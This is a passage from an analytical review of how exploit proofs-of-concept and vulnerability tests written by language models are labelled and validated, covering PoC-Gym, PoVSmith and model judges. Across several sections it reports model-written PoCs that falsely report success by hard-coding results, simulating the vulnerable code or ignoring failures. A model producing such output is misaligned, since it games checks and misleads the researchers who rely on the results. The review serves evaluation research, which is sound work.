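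For each trial, they calculated the treatment's odds ratio once from the blinded assessors' judgements and once from the unblinded assessors' judgements. The odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The result averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which means that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect on the odds by 36% on average.

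A few wrong judgements were enough to produce this difference. In the typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of the patients would have removed it. The two kinds of assessor disagreed on far more patients, 22% in the median trial, but most of those disagreements cancelled out.

An invented example shows how this could happen with exploits. Two generators each produce 100 PoCs that pass a check, and 80 from each are genuine. The labeller built the first generator and judges every PoC correctly except for six bad ones from that generator, which they label genuine. The labelled odds of failure are then 14 to 86 for the first generator and 20 to 80 for the second, so the odds ratio is about 0.65 when it should be 1. Mislabelling 3% of the PoCs is enough to produce almost exactly the average exaggeration in the trials. Measured against the truth, the labeller's kappa would be about 0.90, which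 most readers would take as a sign of excellent labelling.

The 36% is a smaller effect than it sounds, since the first tool's success rate in the example rises only from 80% to 86%. That is enough to make one of two equally good tools look better than the other, but it wouldn't make a bad tool look good.

A second review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013), looked at outcomes that assessors rate on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68%, though the confidence interval was wide (14% to 230%).

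Other evidence is less worrying. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combines four analyses that compared blinded trials with separate unblinded ones. Across objective and subjective outcomes together, the average difference was negligible. It does report exaggeration for subjective outcomes, but two of its three figures for these are the 2012 and 2013 results, so they don't independently confirm those results. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers drug harms rather than benefits in 858 trials. Blinding the assessors made no difference on average, even for subjective outcomes. Comparing separate trials is a weaker method because they may differ in many ways besides blinding. Still, it would be wrong to assume that everyone who knows what they are judging inflates the result.

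People who judge subjective outcomes in good faith can lean towards the result they hope for, and high agreement doesn't rule this out. This general lesson applies better to authors who label their own tool's output than the measured size of the bias does. In individual trials, the ratio between the unblinded and blinded results ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction. The measurements are also less applicable because exploit labels are partly objective.

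Two differences could make the problem worse for exploits. Unblinded assessors in the trials recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients, but also 18% fewer in the control group, so some of their generosity cancelled out when the trial compared the groups. A success rate for a single tool has no control group, so none of the labeller's generosity cancels out. The developers of a tool may also care more about the result than a typical trial assessor does. Hróbjartsson and colleagues expect a larger bias from assessors with a strong preference, although in their 2012 data an assessor's involvement in the trial was not significantly linked to the size of the bias. With only 21 trials, they could easily have missed such a link.

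PoCGen's single labeller was in just this position, but nobody appears to have had blinded and unblinded people label the same exploits.

### Anchoring on a verdict or an explanation

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept an automatic system's output without checking it properly. A labeller who inspects only the PoCs that a runtime check accepted already knows the check's verdict on each one. The PoC may also include fluent, confident comments by the model explaining why the attack works. A labeller who reads these comments first may follow the model's account of the code instead of working out what the code does. Someone who re-examines their own labels after seeing a model's verdict could be swayed in the same way.

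No controlled experiment appears to have tested either kind of anchoring in people who label exploits. The closest recent experiment, reported in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), concerns patches. Participants saw four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with two patches, and chose the better patch. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, then let them choose again. Language models had written all eight patches. The analysis covers 93 people (79 master's students and 14 professionals).

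Some participants switched to the patch they now believed a person had written. A few said this was why, but most explanations didn't mention who had written the patches. The experiment shows that a label with no bearing on the code can change some people's technical judgement. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked that both could fix the flaw, so the experiment doesn't show that the label led anyone into error. Such a label may be enough to change people's choices when neither option is clearly wrong.

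These participants were less favourable to work they thought a machine had done, which is the opposite of automation bias. Someone who labels PoCs from a single generator knows that a model wrote all of them, so a general distrust of models might make the labels stricter. But people don't distrust every tool equally. Iannone and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Papotti and colleagues, in which reviewers were more willing to accept patches from a specialised security tool than from a general repair tool. People might similarly trust a runtime check more if it was built for one type of flaw.

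In the first round, before participants learned who had written each patch, they rated the patches on several points, and Iannone and colleagues calculated how well these ratings predicted which patch they chose. One extra point for understanding how a patch removed the flaw multiplied the odds of choosing it by about 2.5, and one extra point for believing that it did remove the flaw multiplied them by about 2.1. These figures are too close to rank, but being easy to understand seems to have mattered about as much as seeming to work. In 29 of 372 explanations, participants mentioned more or better comments as a reason for their choice. That is a sensible reason to choose a patch that colleagues will have to maintain, but it could mislead someone judging a PoC, because a model can write clear comments for an attack that does nothing.

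Other experiments have tested anchoring in language models that review code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how such models respond to the results of analysis tools, describes an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues added notes to pieces of code, including notes that an automatic analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable. The notes influenced all eight models tested, mainly by changing how readily they reported flaws. They had less effect on the models' ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. If people responded in the same way, a labeller who knew that a PoC had passed a check would accept more PoCs, both good and bad. But these results come from models, and even for models the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Thornton with 100 samples, misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models.

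Anchoring can also affect how researchers check each other's labels. In the study by Iannone and colleagues, one author sorted the participants' written explanations into categories, partly from a model's suggestions, and a second author confirmed the category for 92 of 100 explanations. It is easier to agree with an existing label than to choose the same one independently, so the 92% can't be compared with a kappa between two people who worked separately, like the 0.41 that Siddiq and colleagues reported.

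### Fatigue and lack of time

Careful inspection is slow, and a tired or hurried labeller is likely to rely on whatever is quickest to see, such as a success message or the check's result. In a preliminary study by Wunder and colleagues, 18 experienced raters scored ten vulnerabilities each, spending about four minutes on each one. Several commented that they felt drained afterwards, and the researchers cut the number to four for the main survey. These comments don't show whether tiredness affected the scores, and the raters' answers to control questions at the end gave no sign that they had become careless.

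Exploit studies require far more than ten judgements. Zhao and colleagues spent over 600 person-hours building environments to run the vulnerable web applications, then about 121 person-hours validating more than 2,900 PoCs, or roughly two and a half minutes per PoC. Two authors reviewed all the outputs independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. If the 121 hours include both people's time, each of them had about 75 seconds per PoC. By comparison, the practitioners in Wunder and colleagues' survey typically took five minutes to assign a single severity score.

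Two and a half minutes may often be enough to judge a PoC, because the environments were ready and the reviewers only had to run it and look at what happened. Many of the PoCs were also similar. Nearly half of GPT-4o's attempts at cross-site scripting, for instance, used the same basic pattern. A quick look can show whether a script ran in the browser, but it is less likely to show whether an attacker could realistically have put it there, or whether the PoC exploited the flaw in the CVE record or a similar one nearby.

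The scoring rule also gave some protection against hasty acceptance. Each model wrote three PoCs for every flaw under the same conditions, and Zhao and colleagues counted a success only if all three worked. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of bad PoCs and the mistakes are independent, the chance of accepting three bad ones is only 1 in 8,000. Under the same assumption, though, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of good PoCs would miss about 14% of the real successes. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because Zhao and colleagues had set the models to vary their output as little as possible, and a reviewer fooled by one PoC could easily be fooled by two more like it.

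The two authors talked through their disagreements, so the final labels don't show how often they disagreed at first, or whether they disagreed more towards the end of the 121 hours. Nobody seems to have measured how fatigue or time pressure affects exploit labels.

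## Exploits that report success without reaching the flaw: PoC-Gym

How often a hurried labeller makes mistakes depends partly on how convincing the bad PoCs are. Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) found 51 PoCs that had passed an automatic check without reaching the known flaw, and read them to find out why. They published the work in February 2026 as *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* and presented a revised version at a workshop in June. Both versions describe PoC-Gym, which generates exploits for known flaws in Java programs.

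The researchers tested PoC-Gym on 20 flaws with three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Sonnet 4 also writes part of the prompt. It reads the CVE description and the project's source code, then writes a goal (one concrete outcome that would prove exploitation) and a test for it. In some runs the prompt also includes a path, which lists the steps by which an attacker's data could travel through the program to a sink. CodeQL, a conventional analysis tool, finds possible paths, and Sonnet 4 picks up to five for each flaw. Each path gets its own run.

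### A runtime check and a location check

A PoC passes PoC-Gym's runtime check if it exits without an error and prints a fixed success marker. If the prompt included a path, the PoC must also reach the sink at the end of that path, which PoC-Gym confirms by logging the code that runs. When a PoC fails, the model gets a short account of the failure and tries again, up to ten attempts in all. Without a path, the check depends only on the exit status and the marker, both of which the PoC controls.

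Gezgin and colleagues then reran every PoC that had passed, this time with logging, and compared the code that ran with the known location of the flaw. The locations come from *CWE-Bench-Java*, a dataset of known Java vulnerabilities with the faulty and repaired code. Its curators worked out the locations by hand from the patches. A PoC passes this location check if the log contains any activity inside the vulnerable method, or inside the vulnerable class if the dataset doesn't give a method. The model gets no feedback from the check, so it can't adjust a PoC to satisfy it.

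| | Runs | Passed the runtime check | Also reached the flaw's location | Share of passes that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path in the prompt | 60 | 52 (86.7%) | 22 (36.7%) | 58% |
| Path in the prompt | 278 | 64 (23.0%) | 43 (15.5%) | 33% |
| All runs | 338 | 116 (34.3%) | 65 (19.2%) | 44% |

The 65 PoCs that reached the right location cover 12 of the 20 flaws, according to the June abstract by Gezgin and colleagues.

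The runtime check alone would also have ranked the models badly. Without a path, gpt-oss-20b passed it on 18 of the 20 flaws, while Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each passed on 17. But only 5 of gpt-oss-20b's 18 PoCs reached the flaw, compared with 8 for Sonnet 4 and 9 for GPT-5.

### Why the numbers don't isolate the effect of a path

Among PoCs that passed the runtime check, the share that missed the flaw was much lower when the prompt included a path. Gezgin and colleagues don't claim that the path helped the models find the flaw, because including it both gave the model more information and added a condition its PoC had to meet. The stricter check would remove some bad PoCs even if the model ignored the path.

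The two success rates, 36.7% and 15.5%, aren't directly comparable either. Each model ran once per flaw without a path but up to five times with one, and a run with a bad path can fail while another run on the same flaw succeeds. Counting flaws instead of runs almost removes the difference. Across the three models, PoCs reached the right location for 22 of 60 combinations of model and flaw without a path, and for 21 of 60 with at least one. The number of combinations that passed the runtime check fell from 52 to 31. So the path condition seems to have filtered out many bad PoCs without producing more good ones, and it took more than four times as many runs. The February version draws much the same conclusion.

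GPT-5 reached two flaws only when it had a path and three others only when it didn't. In the February version, Gezgin and colleagues judged 60% of the selected paths invalid. If a path leads to the wrong sink, the runtime check can reject a PoC that exploits the real flaw, and the model then uses its remaining attempts trying to reach that sink.

### When the prompt points the wrong way

For each of the 51 PoCs that passed the runtime check but missed the flaw, Gezgin and colleagues read the code, the prompt, the path if there was one, and the log, then chose one main reason for the failure. They describe seven reasons, each with an example. Two are mistakes made before the model wrote any exploit code.

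One cause is a wrong or unhelpful description of the flaw in the prompt. In one example, the flaw is in plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks archives, and it let a malicious archive write files outside the destination folder. The prompt explains this class of flaw in general terms but not what is wrong in this library. The PoC builds a plausible malicious archive but unpacks it with Java's standard tools instead of plexus-archiver. It then creates a marker file itself, confirms that the file exists and reports success. Someone in a hurry would see an attack archive, a new file and a success message, but the log shows that the library's unpacking code never ran.

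Gezgin and colleagues blame the description, but that is debatable. The prompt does name plexus-archiver and mention that it mishandles archive entries during extraction. The PoC also imitates what the library does and produces its own evidence, so another labeller could reasonably have given it a different reason. Choosing one main reason per PoC hides this overlap, so the frequency of each reason supports only weak conclusions.

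The other is a wrong path in Hutool, a collection of Java utilities that had a similar flaw in its code for extracting archives. Sonnet 4 chose a path through different code, which lists the contents of a Java archive. The PoC calls the listing function with a suspicious-looking file path and reports success if the call returns. It can also report success if the call fails, as long as the error message contains part of that path. This is harder to catch than the plexus-archiver example, because the right library runs and a log can confirm that the PoC reached its assigned sink. A labeller has to compare that sink with the CVE record and notice that the flaw is in extracting archives, not listing them.

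### PoCs that attack their own code

In a hard-coded result, the PoC itself supplies the outcome that the attack was meant to produce. The example targets Apache Dubbo, a framework that lets programs call each other over a network. Dubbo had a flaw in how it handled routing rules containing scripts. The PoC defines its own script engine and runs the supposed attack there instead of in Dubbo's routing code. In a long program this looks like routine setup, though the engine's name, "FakeJS", is a fairly strong hint that it is not. The conclusive evidence is a log showing that the code responsible for the result belongs to the PoC.

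Another PoC for plexus-archiver is more convincing because it simulates the flaw. It contains its own version of the library's unpacking routine, with the safety check left out and a comment identifying it as the vulnerable code. This routine can write a file outside the destination folder, so a labeller who checks only for the file would find it. The code also closely resembles the flaw in the CVE record, which someone comparing the two might take as confirmation. But the log shows that the PoC never calls the library's own unpacking routine.

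Running these PoCs against the patched library would also expose them, because they would still report success after a fix to code they never use. Gezgin and colleagues had the patched versions but ran the PoCs only on the vulnerable ones.

### PoCs that use the right library

The remaining three reasons are harder to spot because the PoC may call the project's real code.

A PoC can contain both a sound success test and an unreliable one. A second PoC for Dubbo sends the framework a malicious rule, waits a second and looks for a file that the attack should have created. It reports success if the file exists, but it also reports success, with a different message, if the file is missing or the attempt causes an error. A comment in the code explains that reaching the vulnerable code is demonstration enough. A labeller who sees the file test may stop reading there. Checking whether the file exists,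 or which message appeared, is enough to detect a false report of success.

Ordinary use can also look like an attack. Plexus-utils, another Java library, can run commands for its caller. Its flaw was mishandling quotation marks, which could let an attacker's text become a command. The published PoC asks the library to run a harmless command that creates a file. The library really runs the command and the file appears, but the input contains nothing that would abuse the quotation marks. Sonnet 4's guidance for this flaw had the right goal, to run a command by exploiting the quotation marks, but its test checked only whether the file existed.

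Finally, some PoCs try methods blindly. The example lists the methods of a class, picks those with names like "unpack" or "extract", and calls them with various combinations of arguments, ignoring any errors. This can look thorough. Unlike a simulation, it could hit the real flaw by luck, so the approach alone doesn't prove that the PoC is bad. A labeller needs to know which call produced the effect and with what arguments, but can't tell from the PoC's source code.

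### Reaching the flaw without exploiting it

The location check catches most of these fakes, but it can't distinguish an attack from ordinary use of the same method, because a harmless command can pass through the same code as a malicious one. Plexus-utils passed the check with all three models, with and without a path, although its published PoC shows ordinary use. That PoC may have come from a run that missed the location, since a flaw counts as reached if any one of its path runs reached it.

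*FaultLine* (Nitin, Ray and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), an earlier exploit generator, gives some idea of how large this gap can be. Before writing a test, its model traces how data reaches the flaw and works out which conditions the input must meet. On 100 known flaws in Java, C and C++ projects, FaultLine's tests reached the vulnerable functions in 31 projects but were correct in only 16. Tests from CodeAct 2.1, a general-purpose agent, reached them in 21 and were correct in 9. These ratios don't carry over directly to PoC-Gym, because its 65 PoCs had at least exited cleanly and printed the marker, but they show that reaching the right function can be easier than writing a correct test.

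In the June version, Gezgin and colleagues read only the PoCs that had failed the location check, so they would have missed any bad PoCs among the 65. They would also have missed any good ones among the 222 runs that failed the runtime check, such as an exploit that exploited the flaw and then ended with an error.

The reference locations also depend on human judgement, because a patch can change several parts of a program and someone had to decide which part was the flaw. A working exploit can fail the check if the marked area is too narrow, and harmless activity can pass if it is too broad, which is a particular risk where the dataset marks a whole class. Gezgin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of these annotations. CyberGym's inconsistent references suggest that the risk is real, though nobody appears to have measured it for these 20 flaws.

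### What the 71.5% counts

The abstract of the February version reports that manual inspection found 71.5% of the PoCs invalid. The June abstract replaces this figure with the 65 successes in 338 runs. Both versions also report that, according to an automatic comparison, 44% of the PoCs that passed the runtime check missed the flaw's location. The 71.5% and 44% are separate measurements, so they don't show a fall in the share of bad PoCs between versions.

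It is less clear what the 71.5% is a percentage of. The February abstract refers to "both successful and failed PoCs", but that version's discussion applies the figure only to successful exploits. The second reading fits the other numbers better. 273 of the 338 runs (80.8%) failed one check or the other. If only 71.5% of all runs were invalid, the inspection must have found about 30 good PoCs that the checks had rejected, and neither version mentions any.

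If the figure refers to the 116 PoCs that passed the runtime check, people rejected about 83 of them. At most 51 of those had missed the flaw's location, so the other 32 or so reached it. That would mean about half of the 65 PoCs that passed both checks were still invalid.

That would be the most important result in the study, but it rests on a rounded percentage and on the assumption that people inspected all 116. The June version describes a narrower inspection and omits the figure without explanation. Neither version seems to report how often the inspectors agreed. The 44% is therefore better supported, though it probably understates the share of bad PoCs, because every PoC that reached the right place counts as good.

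### The comparison with FaultLine

According to the February abstract, PoC-Gym's success rate was 21% higher than FaultLine's. The difference is actually 21 percentage points. On the 14 flaws that both studies covered, PoC-Gym's best result was 8 and FaultLine's was 5.

PoC-Gym had several chances to produce that best result. In its per-project results, GPT-5 reached 8 of the 14 flaws without a path and 6 with one, while gpt-oss-20b reached 5 and 3. FaultLine's result came from rerunning the PoCs that its developers had published. Four of its nine failures were failed builds, which reveal little about whether the exploit's idea was sound. Four others didn't reach the flaw, and in the last, the test didn't detect the flaw in the vulnerable version.

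The two systems also had different standards for success. Nitin and colleagues designed FaultLine's tests to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one, while PoC-Gym's PoCs only had to report success and reach the right location. Ordinary use of a library could meet PoC-Gym's standard, but it would normally give the same result before and after a repair.

Comparing versions also has a weakness. Nitin and colleagues found that agents sometimes write a test that only searches the source code for the vulnerable line. Such a test can fail before the repair and pass afterwards without running the program. A location check would reject it, so each method can catch a fake that the other would accept.

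*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* also compares its system with FaultLine, and attributes FaultLine's poor precision to its lack of conventional program analysis. PoC-Gym's results are compatible with that explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the lead was three flaws, the standards differed and several builds failed. Both comparisons also come from developers of competing tools.

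## Two labellers and a model's second opinion: PoVSmith

One person labelled every exploit in PoCGen, so nobody can tell how much the labels depend on who assigned them. PoVSmith, published in May 2026, had two people label each exploit separately and a third settle differences. It also used a language model to judge each exploit, and reported enough counts to compare the model's judgements with the people's.

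PoVSmith writes exploits for Java applications that use a library with a known vulnerability. Such an application may still be safe if it never calls the faulty function or passes it only harmless data. *How Can ChatGPT Support Human Security Testers* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes developers who distrusted warnings about libraries and wanted to see an attack work on their own program. PoVSmith's developers reused 33 of that study's 49 pairs of application and library. They left out the other 16 because 15 applications no longer compiled and one used a repaired version of the library.

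Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, first looks for public methods in the application that lead to the vulnerable library function. It then adapts a test that demonstrates the flaw in the library itself, so that the malicious input goes through the application. Codex runs the adapted test and tries again if it judges the result inadequate. A script then runs the final version, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, judges from the test and the log whether the test triggers the vulnerability. Codex reported 158 public methods that lead to a vulnerable function. People confirmed 152 of them, and Codex wrote one test for each of those.

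### Three conditions and two examples

A test counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- It reuses the malicious input from the library's test.
- It expects the vulnerable program to behave as it does in the library's test, or in a closely related way.
- The log confirms that the program did behave that way.

One published success involves dom4j, an XML library. Vulnerable versions accept element names containing a character that XML forbids, which lets an attacker tamper with a document, while repaired versions throw an error. The application tcpser4j uses dom4j to save a phone book. PoVSmith's test passes a name containing such a character to the method that saves the phone book, and fails with a particular message if dom4j throws no error. The log contains that message, so dom4j accepted the name and the test meets all three conditions.

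But the test doesn't show that an outsider could choose the name. Other code can call a public method, but whether an outsider's data ever reaches it depends on the rest of the application. None of the three conditions covers this, so "genuine" here means that the flaw can be triggered through the application's public methods, which is weaker than showing that someone could attack the application in use.

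The published failure involves Fastjson, a library that reads JSON data. Its flaw can let an attacker run code by making the program create objects it shouldn't. The test passes the library test's input to an application's method and confirms that the method returns nothing, as it ordinarily does when data is missing. It then reads Fastjson's version number and, if the version is older than the repaired release, throws an error reporting a vulnerable version. The test meets the first condition but not the other two. It would throw the same error for an application that used the old library safely, so it gives a developer no more information than the original warning.

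A labeller who read only the log could easily accept this test, since the log reports an error and mentions a vulnerable version. PoVSmith's developers plan to run tests against both versions of the library, but that probably wouldn't expose this one either, because it should fail with the old version and pass with the new one, as a genuine test would. FaultLine's developers had the same trouble with tests that only searched the source code for the vulnerable line. PoVSmith's developers also plan to look for misleading error messages, which would be more useful here.

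### What the people and the models decided

The labellers judged 84 of the 152 tests genuine (55%). Of the other 68 tests, 37 ran but showed no vulnerable behaviour, 11 stopped on an unrelated error before reaching the library function, 7 never passed the malicious input to that function, 2 didn't call the intended method, and 11 apparently didn't compile. A genuine test may have been impossible for some of the 37, because the application's developers had added their own protection or used the library in a way that nobody can exploit.

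GPT-5.1 accepted more of the tests, labelling 103 genuine, 35 not genuine and 14 "unknown". Most of the unknowns hadn't compiled, and the PoVSmith paper counts all 14 as rejections.

| | People: genuine | People: not genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1: genuine | 69 | 34 | 103 |
| GPT-5.1: not genuine | 15 | 34 | 49 |
| Total | 84 | 68 | 152 |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the people on 69 + 34 = 103 tests, or 68%. It also called 103 tests genuine, but the match is a coincidence. Someone who accepted every test without reading it would have agreed with the people on 84, or 55%.

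Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.33 when calculated from the table. Observed agreement is 103/152 = 0.678. Both would say "genuine" by chance with probability (103/152) × (84/152) = 0.3745, and "not genuine" with probability (49/152) × (68/152) = 0.1442, for a total of 0.519. Kappa is therefore (0.678 − 0.519) / (1 − 0.519). If the 152 tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.48, but the tests come from only 33 applications, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

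PoVSmith's developers conclude that GPT-5.1 was slightly better at recognising failures than successes, because people agreed with 69% of its rejections and 67% of its acceptances. Those percentages show how far to trust each kind of verdict, not how well GPT-5.1 recognises bad tests. It accepted 69 of the 84 genuine tests (82%), but rejected only 34 of the 68 bad ones (50%). Some of the tests it rejected didn't compile, which a script could have detected. If it rejected all 11 tests that didn't compile, it rejected only 23 of the other 57 bad tests.

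GPT-5.1 also rated its confidence in each verdict, but every rating was "high", so the ratings couldn't help people decide which tests to inspect first.

Codex judged its own tests correctly in 94 of 152 cases (62%). It kept retrying until it judged a test successful or gave up, so its final tests tended to be ones it had judged successful. GPT-5.1 did better by only nine tests. The PoVSmith paper suggests this is because GPT-5.1 read logs from PoVSmith's script, whereas Codex relied on its own account of the run, which could be wrong.

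PoVSmith would have reported a success rate of 68% instead of 55% if it had relied on GPT-5.1's judgments. GPT-5.1 made 49 errors, but the 15 false negatives would have offset some of the 34 false positives, so the total would have been only 19 successes too high. About a third of the 103 tests it accepted were bad.

### Whether 0.33 is a poor result

A rare label can drag kappa down, but that excuse isn't available for GPT-5.1, since PoVSmith's tests split fairly evenly between genuine and not.

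The task may simply be hard. Most of PoVSmith's genuine tests show that the flaw is present by failing, as with dom4j, but others do so by passing. Some produce the same error as the library's own test, and others produce a completely different one. A judge therefore has to work out what each test's result would mean before using the log. Long logs make this harder. PoVSmith found that full logs misled GPT, so it replaced one of the two log files with a short summary. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, most disagreements between model judges and human annotators came in runs with very long logs.

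Model judges have done much better on an easier task. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used one to decide whether a reported finding matched the evidence for a known vulnerability. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. The researchers then checked every finding the judge had accepted across the evaluation and found one false acceptance, compared with GPT-5.1's 34. This task is easier because it mostly means comparing two accounts of a flaw, while PoVSmith's judge had to decide whether a program had done what its author claimed.

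To tell whether a task is hard or the judge is bad, we need to know how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 model judges and counts one as human-level if it agrees with the human annotators about as well as they agree with each other, which was an average kappa of 0.801. A kappa of 0.33 would fall far short of that standard, but people may agree less about vulnerabilities.

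Zhang and Chen (2026) found some evidence that they do in *VulValidate*. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 5.0, checks whether functions labelled vulnerable in public datasets really are. It tries to trigger the flaw and compares the program before and after its repair. Zhang and Chen compared the agent's decisions with labels from two earlier studies in which people examined the same functions.

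| Comparison, functions from the BigVul dataset | Functions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and first human study | 92 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Agent and second human study | 63 | 68% | 0.36 |
| First and second human study | 70 | 77% | 0.55 |

The agent's agreement with the second study, 0.36, is close to GPT-5.1's 0.33. But the two human studies' agreement with each other was only 0.55, so even a sensible judge could hardly have agreed closely with both. Part of the disagreement also came from definitions, because Zhang and Chen count any real security defect in a function, whether or not it is the reported one. In 17 of the agent's 21 disagreements with the first study, the agent had confirmed a defect in a function that people called secure. Usually the people had called it secure because they thought the code change wasn't a security repair or that the reported flaw was in another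 function.

These labels concern functions rather than exploits, so 0.55 isn't an upper limit for PoVSmith. GPT-5.1's kappa of 0.33 would be nearly as good as a person's if PoVSmith's two labellers had started with a kappa of 0.4, but far worse if they had started at 0.9. GPT-5.1 accepted half of the bad tests, which makes the second case more likely but doesn't prove it.

### A second look at the disagreements

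PoVSmith's developers acknowledge that their labels could be biased, and describe two precautions. The two labellers worked separately, and they treated GPT-5.1's verdict as a second opinion, examining the code and logs again when it differed from theirs.

A second look can catch mistakes. If GPT-5.1 rejects a test because the test never calls the library, a labeller who missed this can confirm it in a minute. Rechecking disputed tests is also a good use of time, since labellers are more likely to have made mistakes on those than on undisputed ones.

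GPT-5.1 then helps to decide the labels used to grade it, which can bias the grading in its favour. Labellers recheck only the disputed tests, so every label they change turns a disagreement into an agreement. The reported 68% agreement probably describes the labels after this recheck, so the original agreement was at most 68%. If the recheck changed eight labels, for example, the original agreement was 95 of 152, or 62.5%. PoVSmith doesn't report how many labels changed.

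Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. The US Food and Drug Administration advises against using it to estimate a diagnostic test's accuracy, and gives an example in which a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). A fully accurate third test then examines the nine disputed patients and supports the new test on eight. Correcting the older test's results to match the third test's raises agreement to 219 of 220 (99.5%), and the new test appears to have made one mistake. It actually made eight, because both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed. Even using a coin flip instead of the third test would raise the apparent agreement. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically don't recommend the practice, because its estimates are biased.

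PoVSmith's two labellers and GPT-5.1 could have made the same mistakes on the 103 tests where they agreed, especially the 69 that both accepted. PoVSmith reports that bad tests were very hard to identify because the tests often look relevant and reuse the malicious input in subtle ways. A test convincing enough to fool two people may well fool a model too. If seven of the 69 were bad and all the other labels were right, the success rate would fall from 55% to 51%, and GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68% to 63%.

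Still, this is a milder case than the FDA's example. Two people had already inspected every test, including those on which GPT-5.1 agreed with them, and used a debugger when the logs weren't detailed enough. They also kept their own verdict on 49 tests where GPT-5.1 disagreed, so they weren't just deferring to it.

*VICBench* (2026), a dataset that identifies the code change that introduced each vulnerability, relied more heavily on the second look. One person and an AI agent each labelled 100 cases and chose the same change in 71. A second person reviewed only the other 29, using the first person's notes and the agent's reasoning. An experienced security engineer then checked a random 11 of the final labels and found no errors. Because the sample was random, it could include cases on which the person and the agent had agreed, and the FDA recommends re-examining some of these. But the sample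 was small, and if 10 of the 100 labels had been wrong, it would have missed all of them about 29% of the time.

It also matters when the labellers see the model's verdict. PoVSmith's developers write that they compared their results with GPT-5.1's and re-examined the differences, which suggests they labelled first. But they also list GPT-5.1's assessment among the outputs people inspected to decide whether each test was genuine, so some labellers may have read its verdict and explanation before labelling.

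Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 annotators to tag quotations from community discussions with themes, and showed some of them a language model's suggestions. Annotators who saw the suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. They weren't any faster, but they felt more confident in most of the comparisons. Using these labels to grade the model significantly raised its measured performance. The annotators were paid online workers, and many quotations had several reasonable answers, so the effect on security researchers reading logs could be much smaller.

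Some studies avoid the problem by withholding the model's output. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of texts labelled with attributes of the speaker, such as being vegetarian, annotators saw it only after making their first judgements. Zhang and Chen withheld it for longer. Two of the authors reviewed 581 of the agent's decisions, and neither saw what the agent had decided until they had finished discussing their own disagreements. Withholding the output prevents the model from causing people's mistakes, though people and the model can still make the same mistake independently.

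### How often the two labellers agreed

PoVSmith apparently doesn't report how often the two labellers agreed before they compared results, or how many tests went to the third person. Readers can't work out either figure from the final labels.

A reader can't tell how often the two labellers disagreed on the 152 tests. With 5 disagreements, nearly every label would rest on two people reaching the same verdict separately, but with 50, a third of the labels would depend on who argued better or on the third person's opinion, and another team could easily have arrived at a number other than 84. It's also unclear whether the three conditions are clear enough to apply consistently. The second, which allows behaviour that is only related to the original, seems the most likely to cause arguments. *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering* (2021)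 found that researchers measure agreement partly to clarify such definitions.

The missing agreement figure would have been easy to report. In *CCISolver* (2025), a study of code comments that no longer match the code, two authors labelled 600 cases separately, discussed their differences and left the hardest cases to a third author. Their kappa before discussion was 0.76.

Both labellers could have been biased in favour of their own tool, and even a high kappa wouldn't have ruled that out. They rejected 45% of its tests, including 34 that GPT-5.1 accepted. This suggests they weren't lenient, but it doesn't show how many tests they should have rejected.

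PoVSmith's comparison with the earlier system from Zhang and colleagues is harder to interpret. Its developers also ran that system, using GPT-5.4, on one task from each of the 33 pairs. They judged 23 of PoVSmith's tests genuine and only 5 of the other system's. A few generous labels couldn't produce a gap that large. But Zhang and colleagues had reported 24 successes from 49 tests with the much older GPT-4.

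Part of the drop comes from small repairs, such as adding a missing dependency. Zhang and colleagues made these by hand, but PoVSmith's developers did not. Five of the original 24 successes had needed them. Excluding those leaves 19 genuine tests among the 26 that compiled unaided, compared with 5 of 16 in the rerun, even though the newer model should have been better. The tasks probably differed too, because Zhang and colleagues picked their methods by hand, while PoVSmith's developers picked one method at random for each pair from those Codex had found. The rerun's labels may also have been stricter. Zhang and colleagues discussed unclear results until they agreed, but they don't describe labelling the tests separately or using the three conditions. Applying those conditions to the original 24 successes would show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

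## When the automatic check itself is wrong: CVE-Bench

People inspected every PoVSmith test, so a labeller's mistake could affect only the test being labelled. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents attack real web applications with known flaws, an automatic check grades every attack. In 2025 the benchmark's developers found that the check had been counting some failed attacks as successes.

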